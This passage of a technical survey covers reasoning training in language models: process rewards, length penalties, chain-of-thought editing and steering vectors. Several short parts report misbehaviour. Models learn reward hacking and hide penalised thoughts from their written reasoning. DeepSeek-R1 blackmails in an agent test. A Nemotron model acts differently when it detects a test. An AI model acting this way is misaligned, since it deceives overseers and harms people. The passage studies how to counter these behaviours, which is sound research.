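Training works despite this because the errors partly average out. A pointless remark that appears equally often in correct and incorrect rollouts receives about as much positive credit as negative. A helpful step appears more often in correct rollouts, so it receives more positive credit than negative. But this averaging takes many rollouts, and it also reinforces habits that are more common in correct rollouts but don't help produce them.

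### Process supervision

Scoring individual steps should assign credit more precisely than scoring only final answers. In the best-known early demonstration, Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to MATH problems and used them to train a reward model. This model graded solutions significantly better than one trained only on final answers, and the resulting system solved 78% of a representative set of test problems. However, they used the reward model to choose among many sampled solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

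A process reward model estimates the probability that a step is correct, given the question and the steps so far. *DeepSeekMath* uses these scores in GRPO. The algorithm adjusts each step's score by subtracting the average across all steps in the group of sampled answers and dividing by the standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the adjusted scores for its own step and all later ones.

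Suppose a rollout has three steps with adjusted scores of 0.5, −1.0 and 0.2. Tokens in the third step get 0.2, those in the second get −1.0 + 0.2 = −0.8, and those in the first get 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.2 = −0.3. The bad step gets the largest penalty, but the good step before it also gets one for leading to it.

Summing step rewards also lets a rollout get a higher total reward by having more good steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that step rewards produce needlessly long reasoning unless the developer adds a constraint on the whole response, and summing may be one reason for this.

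DeepSeek tried process reward models for R1 and gave them up for three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, the model being trained learns to exploit the grader, earning a high reward through behaviour that defeats the purpose of the task, which is called reward hacking. In the typical case, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the grader rewards steps that look plausible, and the model may learn to sound right while becoming less reliable. The model may also learn to leave a penalised thought out of its written reasoning and act on it anyway.

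Even simple scoring of the reasoning text has side effects. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added a reward when training R1 equal to the share of the chain of thought written in the target language. This made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

Work since then has mostly tried to get step scores with fewer resources and to tie them to outcomes. The method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs no step labels for training. A model reads a solution, reasons about it, marks each step as right or wrong and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. Only that prediction determines its reward. Checking the steps carefully improves the prediction, so training also improves the model's judgments of the steps. With 3,200 training examples, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of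 finding errors in solutions. It beat GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, which the researchers had only prompted to do the task, but not OpenAI's older o1-mini. A model that is good at finding errors can still be open to exploitation when another model trains against it.

Language models can take a wrong step and then correct it, and reasoning models do this often. A grader that treats each step independently has no direct way to represent these corrections. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) models each step as something that may break a sound line of reasoning or repair a broken one. The method learns what breaks and repairs look like from a small number of step labels, and uses plentiful final-answer labels to check the outcome of the whole chain.

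Step grading has a clearer role where there is no short answer to check, as in mathematical proofs. DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning itself in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which trained one verifier to find faults in proofs and another to catch faults that the first had invented. It then rewarded the proof-writing model for proofs that the first verifier scored highly. For problems with checkable answers, the usual approach in 2026 is closer to that of *VeriGate* (2026), which adds step scores to GRPO but treats the verified final answer as the more trustworthy signal.

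On-policy distillation provides a training signal at every token without grading steps. The model being trained writes the rollout, and a teacher model's probabilities at each position serve as the target. This combines the detailed targets of supervised fine-tuning with training on the model's own text. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on-policy distillation replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage that DeepSeek used for its previous model, although the company still trains specialists in particular subjects with GRPO.

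### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Developers often want the same answers from less text, and the obvious way to get them is to make length part of the reward. In the formula that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) takes as its starting point, a correct response of n tokens earns

r = 1 − γn

and an incorrect one earns 0, where γ is a small constant. Suppose γ is 0.0005 and the model writes four rollouts for one question. Two are correct, with lengths of 400 and 900 tokens. The average reward is (0.8 + 0.55 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.3375.

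| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Credit for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 400 tokens | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correct, 900 tokens | 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Incorrect | 0 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Incorrect | 0 | −0.34 | −0.34 |

Without the length term, both correct rollouts would have an advantage of 0.5. With it, every token in the short rollout gets more than twice the credit of every token in the long one. The extra 500 tokens might restate the question three times, or they might contain the kind of check that would catch an error on another problem. The advantages are the same in both cases because the length term depends only on the number of tokens.

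On easy questions, length can become the only thing that makes the rewards differ. If all four rollouts are correct, one with 400 tokens and three with 900, the average reward is 0.6125. The short rollout gets an advantage of 0.19 and the others get −0.06, so training makes the longer rollouts less likely even though they are correct. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this effect much stronger. The short rollout's advantage becomes 1.73, compared with 1.33 for the short correct rollout in the mixed group, so training would reinforce being brief on an easy question more than being both brief and correct on a harder one.

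The size of the constant γ also matters. At γ = 0.0005, a correct response of more than 2,000 tokens gets a lower reward than a wrong one. *ExpThink* (2026) tested a similarly harsh penalty on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in which correct but wordy answers received no reward, the same as wrong answers. The model learned to write very short, mostly wrong responses, and its accuracy fell to 7.9% on AIME 2024 and 43.6% on MATH-500. When wordy correct answers kept half their reward, accuracy was 28.8% and 82.2%, respectively.

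*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares several ways of applying the penalty to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The averages below cover six tests of mathematics, science and coding.

| Reward | Length penalty | Average accuracy | Average tokens | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 42.3% | 9,988 | 83.4% | 26.7% |
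| Answer | On the whole response | 42.6% | 5,146 | 79.5% | 29.8% |
| Steps | None | 40.9% | 5,205 | 79.9% | 27.1% |
| Answer and steps | None | 45.7% | 6,613 | 85.7% | 32.5% |
| Answer and steps | Fixed amount per step | 42.7% | 2,930 | 83.7% | 25.2% |
| Answer and steps | Uniform | 46.3% | 5,499 | 86.4% | 32.9% |
| Answer and steps | Adaptive | 46.5% | 4,367 | 86.5% | 34.0% |

On average, the penalty on the whole response halves the length and leaves accuracy unchanged, but accuracy on MATH-500 falls by 3.9 points. MATH-500 is the easiest of the six tests for this model, and length dominates the reward on easy questions. The adaptive penalty avoids this loss, though the comparison is not quite fair because the adaptive penalty is combined with step rewards. Compared with the uniform penalty, which has the same step rewards, it uses about a fifth fewer tokens at practically the same accuracy.

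In the table, process supervision with step rewards alone left the model slightly worse than no further training, while combining step rewards with a reward for the answer improved the model by 3.4 points.

Length penalties are now a normal part of training commercial models. DeepSeek uses different penalties and length limits to give the V4 models three levels of reasoning effort, so users can choose how much reasoning to pay for.

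### Editing the reasoning as the model writes it

All these methods change the weights. A developer who controls the sampling program can instead change the text as the model writes it. In April 2026, researchers compared three ways of doing this.

- In targeted substitution, a program watches for phrases that signal the unwanted behaviour. When one appears, the program cuts the text there, puts in a prepared sentence and lets the model carry on.
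- In random insertion, the program adds the same prepared sentence at random places, on average about once every tenth of the reasoning, without watching for anything.
- In resampling, the program goes back to just before the phrase and lets the model write again until the phrase is gone, up to ten times.

In one setting, DeepSeek-R1 could use blackmail while acting as an agent, and the researchers counted how often it refrained. Another setting used a Nemotron model that earlier researchers had trained to add type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles, only when it saw signs of a test. The aim was to make it write code as it would in ordinary use. A third setting tested whether editing could stop reward hacking, and the program checked for "cheat" and for mentions of a file of expected outputs.

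Random insertion generally worked best. Targeted substitution did better only on reward hacking, possibly because the phrases in that setting better predicted the behaviour. In the blackmail setting, it made little difference whether the insertions came every 3% or every 12% of the reasoning. Random insertion also improved on a prompt the researchers had already optimised for the same purpose.

Resampling usually removed the phrase within one or two attempts, but the model then went on to the same behaviour in other words. This makes sense because the text before the phrase was unchanged, and the model was already heading towards the behaviour when it wrote the phrase. A prepared sentence, by contrast, adds something the model was unlikely to write itself. In one evaluation example, the program replaced "Wait, but" with a statement that this was clearly ordinary use, and the model went on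 to write code without type hints.

These results suggest that inserted text easily diverts a model, but von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took correct reasoning by nine open models on 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine had solved. They cut each chain of thought at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. Some changes were meant to be harmless, such as a paraphrase or a correct step by another model. Others added random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The hostile ones added a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the start of reasoning on an unrelated topic. The model that wrote the original reasoning then continued from the altered text eight times.

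In most conditions, the models still solved nearly all problems in at least five of the eight continuations. Early changes did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. Some of its failures may be ordinary inconsistency, since a weak model that has solved a problem once will not solve it every time. When the researchers let one model finish another's altered reasoning, recovery depended mostly on which model finished it. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when it took over from the smallest model, compared with 67% when the roles were reversed.

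Recovery could require much longer reasoning. After a Wikipedia paragraph, the smallest model's reasoning grew by 665%, Phi-4-reasoning-plus's by 625%, and the other seven models' by between 53% and 167%. The increase for Phi-4-reasoning-plus is weak evidence of the Wikipedia paragraph's effect, because its reasoning grew by about 400% even after a correct step.

The models usually recovered by expressing doubt. In unaltered reasoning, about 15% of sentences questioned what came before. That share jumped after most changes to the reasoning and returned to normal within about five sentences. Appending "Wait" after the change sometimes helped more. On the logic problems, it raised recovery by 20.5 points when reasoning on an unrelated topic interrupted the model early, but by less than one point after a wrong step, which the models mostly caught without it.

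Paraphrasing did the most consistent harm, even though it kept the meaning. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of the sentences that followed. Paraphrasing just the first tenth of the reasoning made several models write about 60% less. This resembles Vitenko's result, where steering away from doubt shortened the reasoning and lowered accuracy on hard problems. The paraphrasing result is weaker evidence about doubt, because a paraphrase also changes many other features of the style.

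One experiment found models easy to divert and the other found them robust, more likely because they used different kinds of text than because one changed the text more often. A false statement in a maths problem conflicts with the question and the earlier steps, so the model can find the conflict and go back. A reminder to consider what is ethical doesn't conflict with anything in the blackmail scenario. The statement that a test is ordinary use is false, but the model has only a few hints that it is false and no calculation that would confirm it. Repetition probably doesn't explain the different results, because von Recum and colleagues also inserted up to five wrong steps, with reasoning in between, and the two strongest models still answered more than 99% of problems correctly.

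## Can a few added vectors replace reasoning training?

Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward normally changes every weight in a model. In May 2025, Sinii and colleagues tested whether this is necessary. They suspected that this training mostly strengthens ways of reasoning the model learned in pretraining. If so, adding the right vector at each layer should give much of the same improvement without changing the original weights.

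Adding a few vectors can mostly replace reasoning training on maths problems, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. But some of these models initially score near zero because they don't give their answers in the form the grader expects, so a large gain in score can involve fairly little change in reasoning.

### Training the vectors on correct answers

The researchers put a vector s(l) at the end of each layer l, so that the layer's output x becomes

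x′ = x + s(l)

The vectors start at zero, so the model initially behaves as usual. It writes several solutions to each problem, and a program gives each solution a reward of 1 if it has the correct answer in a marked box and 0 otherwise. The policy gradient then adjusts the vectors while the weights stay frozen. The same vectors apply to every token of every problem. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and 1,536 numbers per activation, so its vectors contain about 43,000 trained numbers.

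Researchers don't have to pick a behaviour such as backtracking, because the reward reinforces any direction that leads to more correct answers. Training on the model's own rollouts also avoids the mismatch in Nwadike and colleagues' experiment.

Sinii and colleagues compared the vectors with full tuning and with LoRA at rank 4, using the same reward for all three. Three of their four models were base models, which have had only pretraining. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had also learned to follow instructions. The researchers trained each model on GSM8K or MATH and tested it on 500 problems from each dataset, sampling eight answers per problem. These are the accuracies when the training and test problems came from the same dataset.

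| Dataset | Model | Before training | Vectors | LoRA | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
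| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

The vectors did better when trained on GSM8K and tested on the harder MATH problems. In that setting they beat full tuning for three of the four models, including a 7.9-point lead for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Across all 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, the vectors beat full tuning in five, tied in one and lost in ten. On average they scored 1.5 points below full tuning, while LoRA scored 0.7 points above it.

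Sinii and colleagues think the vectors sometimes beat full tuning because they have too few trainable parameters to overfit. The full-tuning runs may also have been weak. The researchers tried only a narrow range of training settings, and full tuning on MATH brought the Llama base model to 27.4%, below what the Instruct version scored before any of this training. Matching full tuning in this experiment therefore doesn't show that the vectors can match the best that reinforcement learning can do.

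The vectors fell short most consistently on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where they were four to seven points behind in every combination, while LoRA was within two points. This may be because a LoRA addition, unlike a fixed vector, depends on the current activation. LoRA was still three points short for the Llama base model on MATH, so the researchers' conclusion that it always closes the remaining gap is a little too strong.

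*Think small*, a later poster by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, used a larger set of training problems and six harder maths tests. Average accuracy with the vectors was within 2.5 points of full tuning for every model. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, rose from about 26% to just over 40% with either method.

### How much of the gain is answer format?

Qwen2.5-1.5B can solve many school word problems, despite its 0.6% score. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested some of the same base models with a different prompt, took the most likely token at each step, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the answers. In their test, the base Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.9% on GSM8K.

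| Model | Test | Untrained, boxed answers | Untrained, judged by Claude | With vectors, boxed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 51.9% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 74.0% | 79.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500 | 1.5% | 39.1% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 28.7% | 66.5% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 0.8% | 32.3% | 22.1% |

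With the Claude-judged score as the baseline, the vectors raise Qwen2.5-1.5B's GSM8K score by 22 points instead of 73. On MATH-500, two of the three models score no higher with trained vectors than they did untrained in the Claude-judged test. The comparison is rough because the prompts, sampling and graders all differ, and Claude may be more lenient than a program that checks only the boxed answer. Still, most of the rise from near zero probably comes from giving the answer in the right format and answering more consistently.

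The choice of baseline also affects the comparison with full tuning, because every method gets the same easy points for format. On GSM8K, the vectors recover 94% of full tuning's gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B when measured from a baseline of 0.6%, but 81% when measured from 51.9%.

The Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct result is better evidence because the model already gave a correct boxed answer to 66% of the GSM8K problems without the vectors. Adding them raised that to 87.2%, the same as full tuning.

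### One word at the start

In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) studied how the trained vectors work. They trained a vector at one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again rewarding correct answers, and tested the models on six sets of maths problems.

In the Qwen model, a vector added only at the last layer produced about half the gain of full tuning. Like Fang and colleagues' last-layer features, this vector can only shift the scores for the next token. It favoured the token "To" most, and almost all of its effect was on the first word of the response. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the untrained model's score by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. A response that opens with "To find the area" is probably more likely to continue as a worked solution.

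The vector is added at every token, but it matters mainly at the first, where the choice of word is usually much more open than in the middle of a sentence. With softmax, the same increase in a word's score changes its probability more when its rivals have similar scores. Suppose the vector adds 2 to the score of "To". If "To" starts one point behind its only rival, its probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73, as in the toy example with "Wait". If it starts ten points behind, as an unsuitable word in the middle of a sentence might, its probability rises only from 0.00005 to 0.0003.

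Sampling explains another part of the gain. The untrained Qwen model averaged 14.3% when the program sampled tokens according to their probabilities, but 24.8% when it always took the likeliest token. Also adding "To" brings the average to about 35%. With sampling, vectors at all layers reached 42.9% and full tuning reached 43.8%. So about 21 of the roughly 29 points that full tuning added were available without training.

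A single vector in one of the middle layers reached about 40%, well above the 29.4% of the last-layer vector, so the middle-layer vectors must do more than choose an opening. Sinii and colleagues could not determine what else they do. They could trace the vector at the second-to-last layer, which works mainly through the feed-forward part. It favours "To", words such as "calculations" over "solution", and symbols that start a new line or a comment in Python code.

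The Llama model showed the same pattern more weakly, with "Step" as its favoured opening. When the program always took the most likely token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the last-layer vector. The vector stays active after the first word, which may have disturbed the later steps.

The vectors often work in related models too. Those trained for the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the Instruct version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 74%. This suggests that the useful directions come from pretraining and can survive further training. However, the vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

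Sinii and colleagues' argument about latent skills assumes that a vector can only amplify features a model already has. Hewitt (2026) gives a reason to doubt this in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. He also found pairs of vectors that each worked for one task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated third task. A vector can therefore have more complicated effects than amplifying one feature. This doesn't show that a vector can teach a model to reason, but it does mean that a vector's success doesn't prove that the model already had the skill in finished form.

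### Steering a base model at the right moments

A fixed vector always shifts a model's activations in the same direction. Venhoff and colleagues instead built a hybrid in which a base model writes the text and receives different vectors at different moments, depending on what a reasoning model is doing. They hypothesized that base models can already perform operations such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and that training teaches them when to use each one.

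They first sorted the reasoning model's sentences into categories. They took about 430,000 sentences from its responses to questions in MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, averaged the activations within each sentence, and trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct these averages. The autoencoders chosen for the hybrids had only 5 to 15 features, far fewer than Fang and colleagues used, with at most three active per sentence. With so few features, each has to cover a broad kind of sentence, such as one that states an intermediate result or applies a known formula.

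OpenAI's o4-mini named the categories. For one model with 15 categories, a person named them without seeing o4-mini's names, and 14 of the 15 names matched fully or partly. The categories barely changed when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points.

Next, the researchers trained one vector per category for the base model. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's responses and noted each position where the two models would have produced different next tokens. At those positions, they used the autoencoder to identify the category from the reasoning model's activations. They then trained that category's vector, and a small network that sets its strength, to make the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token.

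The hybrid writes a new solution one token at a time, with both models reading the text so far.

1. If both models would choose the same next token, the hybrid writes it.
2. If they disagree, the autoencoder finds the most active category in the reasoning model.
3. The program adds the vector for that category to the base model's activations, about 37% of the way through its layers, and the base model chooses the token.

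The measure of success is the share of the gap between the two models that the hybrid closes:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

For example, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1% on MATH-500, a reasoning model trained from it scored 95.8%, and a hybrid of the two scored 81.8%. The hybrid gained 20.7 of the 34.7 points separating the two models, or 60%.

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs. Four of the reasoning models came from Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), a project that applies reinforcement learning directly to base models. Four others were trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses with supervised fine-tuning. The last, QwQ-32B, was fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning. The three tests were GSM8K, MATH-500 and another 1,000 MATH problems.

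| Base model | Reasoning model | Base, MATH-500 | Hybrid, MATH-500 | Reasoning model, MATH-500 | Average gap recovered, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | −2% |
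| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | −3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 20% |

The four models trained only by reinforcement learning average 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but this matches the average of the other five pairs, which include QwQ-32B. The four distilled pairs alone average 8.5%.

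The cleanest comparison is between ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-32B, which start from the same base model and reach similar scores. Steering recovers over three times as much of the gap for ORZ-32B as for R1-Distill-32B. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while distillation also gives it new ones. This makes sense because reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own responses, whereas distillation trains it to imitate a stronger model that may reason in unfamiliar ways.

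On the two sets of MATH problems, the larger ORZ pairs, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap, compared with the overall average of 76%. The smallest pair recovered nearly all of it, but its reasoning model scored only about ten points higher than its base model on these problems.

### How much help does the reasoning model give?

The hybrid cannot replace reasoning training, because it needs a trained reasoning model to run. That model processes every token of the base model's solution, and its activations determine which of a few vectors to add. It also supplied the target tokens used to train the vectors.

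Venhoff and colleagues argue that the hints are too few and too vague to reveal the answers. For the ORZ pairs, the program steers only 5% to 12% of the tokens. Each choice among 15 vectors conveys at most about 4 bits of information, although the varying strength could add more. These choices are very unlikely to encode a solution.

The timing of steering can also give the base model information beyond which strategy to use. If the base model is about to write a wrong number and the reasoning model would write the right one, the program uses that disagreement to steer the base model just before its mistake. In one MATH-500 problem, the hybrid made an estimate, checked it, concluded that it was too low and found the correct answer of 17, while the unsteered model settled on a wrong answer. The reasoning model may have helped by identifying a point where checking is generally useful, or by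 detecting that this estimate was wrong.

The researchers' control experiments show that the hybrid's parts matter, but they don't distinguish between these two explanations. The experiments used the 1.5-billion and 32-billion-parameter ORZ pairs, whose hybrids normally recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Picking the category at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made both hybrids worse than their base models. With steering at random positions, the smaller hybrid was slightly worse than its base model and the larger one recovered 28% of the gap. A stronger test would use only the base model's activations to decide when to steer.

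The low figure for distilled models is also open to interpretation. Distillation changes more of the text, and the program had to steer 12% to 24% of the tokens for those pairs. Five to fifteen vectors may be too few to reproduce such a large change, even if the base model has all the necessary skills. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their training method, rather than missing skills, could be responsible for the low figure.

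Some independent evidence suggests that distillation changes a model's internal directions. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a direction controlling cognitive biases in an instruction-tuned model did not work cleanly in a distilled reasoning model of the same architecture. But they added the direction at one fixed strength, and the distilled model may have needed a different strength.

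### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

In November 2026, an MIT experiment seemed to show a new way to improve a model's reasoning. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without gradient-based training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers predicted that language models would soon optimise neural networks by reasoning directly about the networks' weights.

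The small model's main problem was getting stuck in loops. Barry (2026) notes in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* that 93% of its MATH-500 answers repeated the same few lines until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that loops. It then took the difference of means between the two kinds and rescaled it to length 1 to get a looping direction u.

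Instead of adding u during generation, Astra edited the last matrix of the feed-forward part in two layers. The output of this matrix is a sum of its columns w(j), each multiplied by the activation h(j) of one neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe such a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. Astra changed some of the columns by

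w(j) → w(j) − α (u · w(j)) u

The dot product u · w(j) measures how far the column points in the looping direction. The edit removes that part of the column when α = 1 and reverses it when α is larger. Suppose u is (1, 0) and a column is (0.5, 1). With α = 6, the column becomes (0.5 − 3, 1) = (−2.5, 1). If its neuron has an activation of 2, the column added 1 in the looping direction before the edit and subtracts 5 after it. If the activation is 0, the edit has no effect.

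Every edited column changes along the same direction, so the whole edit of one matrix adds

(v · h) u

to the residual stream, where h lists the neurons' activations and v holds one number for each column. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, point out that this is a form of activation steering. The direction is fixed, and its strength depends on the model's current state. They improved on the edit by training v. Barry reports that a steering vector does the same job as the edit.

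This is also the simplest kind of LoRA, with rank 1. LoRA at rank 4 combines four such directions, whose strengths vary separately. The Astra edit can be called a change to the weights or to the activations, depending partly on how it is implemented.

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, observes that Astra wrote Python programs for this experiment, unlike some of those with tiny networks, so it did not work out the edit just by looking at the numbers. According to Barry, it took about 15 minutes to find u and about eight hours to choose the columns and α. On training problems, accuracy rose from about 9% to 33% when Astra edited every column with α = 1, and to 55% when it edited only 64 columns per layer with α = 6. A random direction gave 12.5%.

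Barry replaced the eight-hour search with a standard optimisation problem, which is to find the smallest v that pushes looping tokens away from u while leaving productive ones nearly unchanged. The solution takes about a minute to compute and changes an eighth as many weights.

| Edit | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | 68.2% | 50.9% | 61.9% |
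| Barry's, with Astra's direction | 69.6% | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Barry's, with a direction from real responses | 65.4% | 47.8% | 60.4% |

Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than the small model's real responses. In Barry's version, the advantage is only about four points on the maths tests and disappears on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

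The improvement on IFEval suggests that the edit did not teach the model mathematics. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the model was never bad at maths and only needed to stop looping. Astra could not meaningfully improve the maths of another small model, Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edits could remove an obstacle to an ability but not add a missing one.

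### Bringing out skills and adding new ones

These experiments are good evidence that small changes to activations can bring out a skill the model already has. A model may have the skill but open its answers badly, loop, omit the box around its final answer or fail to check its work at the right time. Vectors can help with all of these problems. If these are the problems a model has, retraining every weight may bring little extra benefit.

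These results are much weaker evidence about whether reinforcement learning can ever add new skills. Whether training adjusts vectors or every weight, the model learns only from problems it already solves some of the time, which favours skills it already has. A longer training run could build on early successes until the model solves problems it never solved at first. Being able to change all the weights might matter more in such a run.

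The success of DeepSeek's distilled models suggests that when a model lacks a skill, copying a stronger model's reasoning is more promising than adding vectors. The hybrids recovered little of what distillation adds. Vectors can also fall short of LoRA on tasks outside mathematics. The forum post *trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* describes training Qwen3-8B to answer questions about activations placed in its prompt. Vectors at every layer came close to LoRA on one test but did much worse on another.

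It isn't clear whether vectors become more or less adequate as models grow. Among the distilled pairs, the larger hybrids recovered more of the gap, perhaps because larger base models can already perform more of the operations. Among the ORZ pairs, the larger hybrids recovered less of the gap on the MATH problems. Sinii and colleagues tested models only up to 14 billion parameters, and they warn that other tasks may need more capacity than the vectors have.

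The evidence is most limited for hard problems. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 18.9% on AIME 2024 with vectors and 30.0% with full tuning, but 17.8% on AIME 2025 with vectors and 13.3% with full tuning. Each test has only 30 problems, so these differences amount to three or four problems at most, and they go in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved none of the AIME 2025 problems with either method.

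## Which gives more reliable control of the same behaviour?

Most experiments so far used different models, aims and tests, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. On benchmarks that give several methods the same target, an instruction in the prompt usually controls a model more reliably than a fixed steering vector, and its advantage grows as the target becomes more specific. Vectors do much better when they act at every layer or their strength changes from token to token.

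Consistency training offers the closest comparison, because researchers train the same model towards either text or activations. Neither signal is better in every case. Activation targets can work well when a misleading cue comes before the question, but they fail when the problem starts in the response or builds up over a conversation.

### Prompts and fixed vectors

AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the starting point for much of this work. It takes concepts from the features of a sparse autoencoder and tests whether each method can get a model to bring them into its answers. A language model rates every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for fluency and for relevance to the question. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

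score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/fluency + 1/relevance)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 scores 1.0, although its ordinary average is 1.5. Forcing a concept into an answer therefore does little to raise the score if the answer no longer addresses the question.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, reproduce the scores for two Gemma models. On the larger, 9-billion-parameter model, prompting scored 1.08, LoRA 0.60, difference-of-means vectors 0.32 and sparse autoencoder features 0.19. Fang and colleagues had more success with sparse autoencoders, perhaps because they kept only features that had already changed the reasoning in a trial, whereas AxBench samples its features at random.

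Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested whether the gap depends on how specific the target is. Their benchmark, SteerEval, has three levels of detail. A level 1 target might be to make the text more redundant. The level 2 target would then be to do this by immediately restating a phrase in other words, and the level 3 target would be to include the exact characters "(i.e.,".

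The benchmark covers language features, sentiment and personality, and has separate targets for reasoning patterns. For each target, the researchers had 70 pairs of example answers for building vectors and 30 test questions. They used a few more questions to choose the best steering strength for each target. GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers much as in AxBench, but on a scale from 0 to 4. The table gives scores for Gemma-2-9B, with the first three columns averaged over the general domains.

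| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Reasoning, level 1 | Reasoning, level 2 | Reasoning, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
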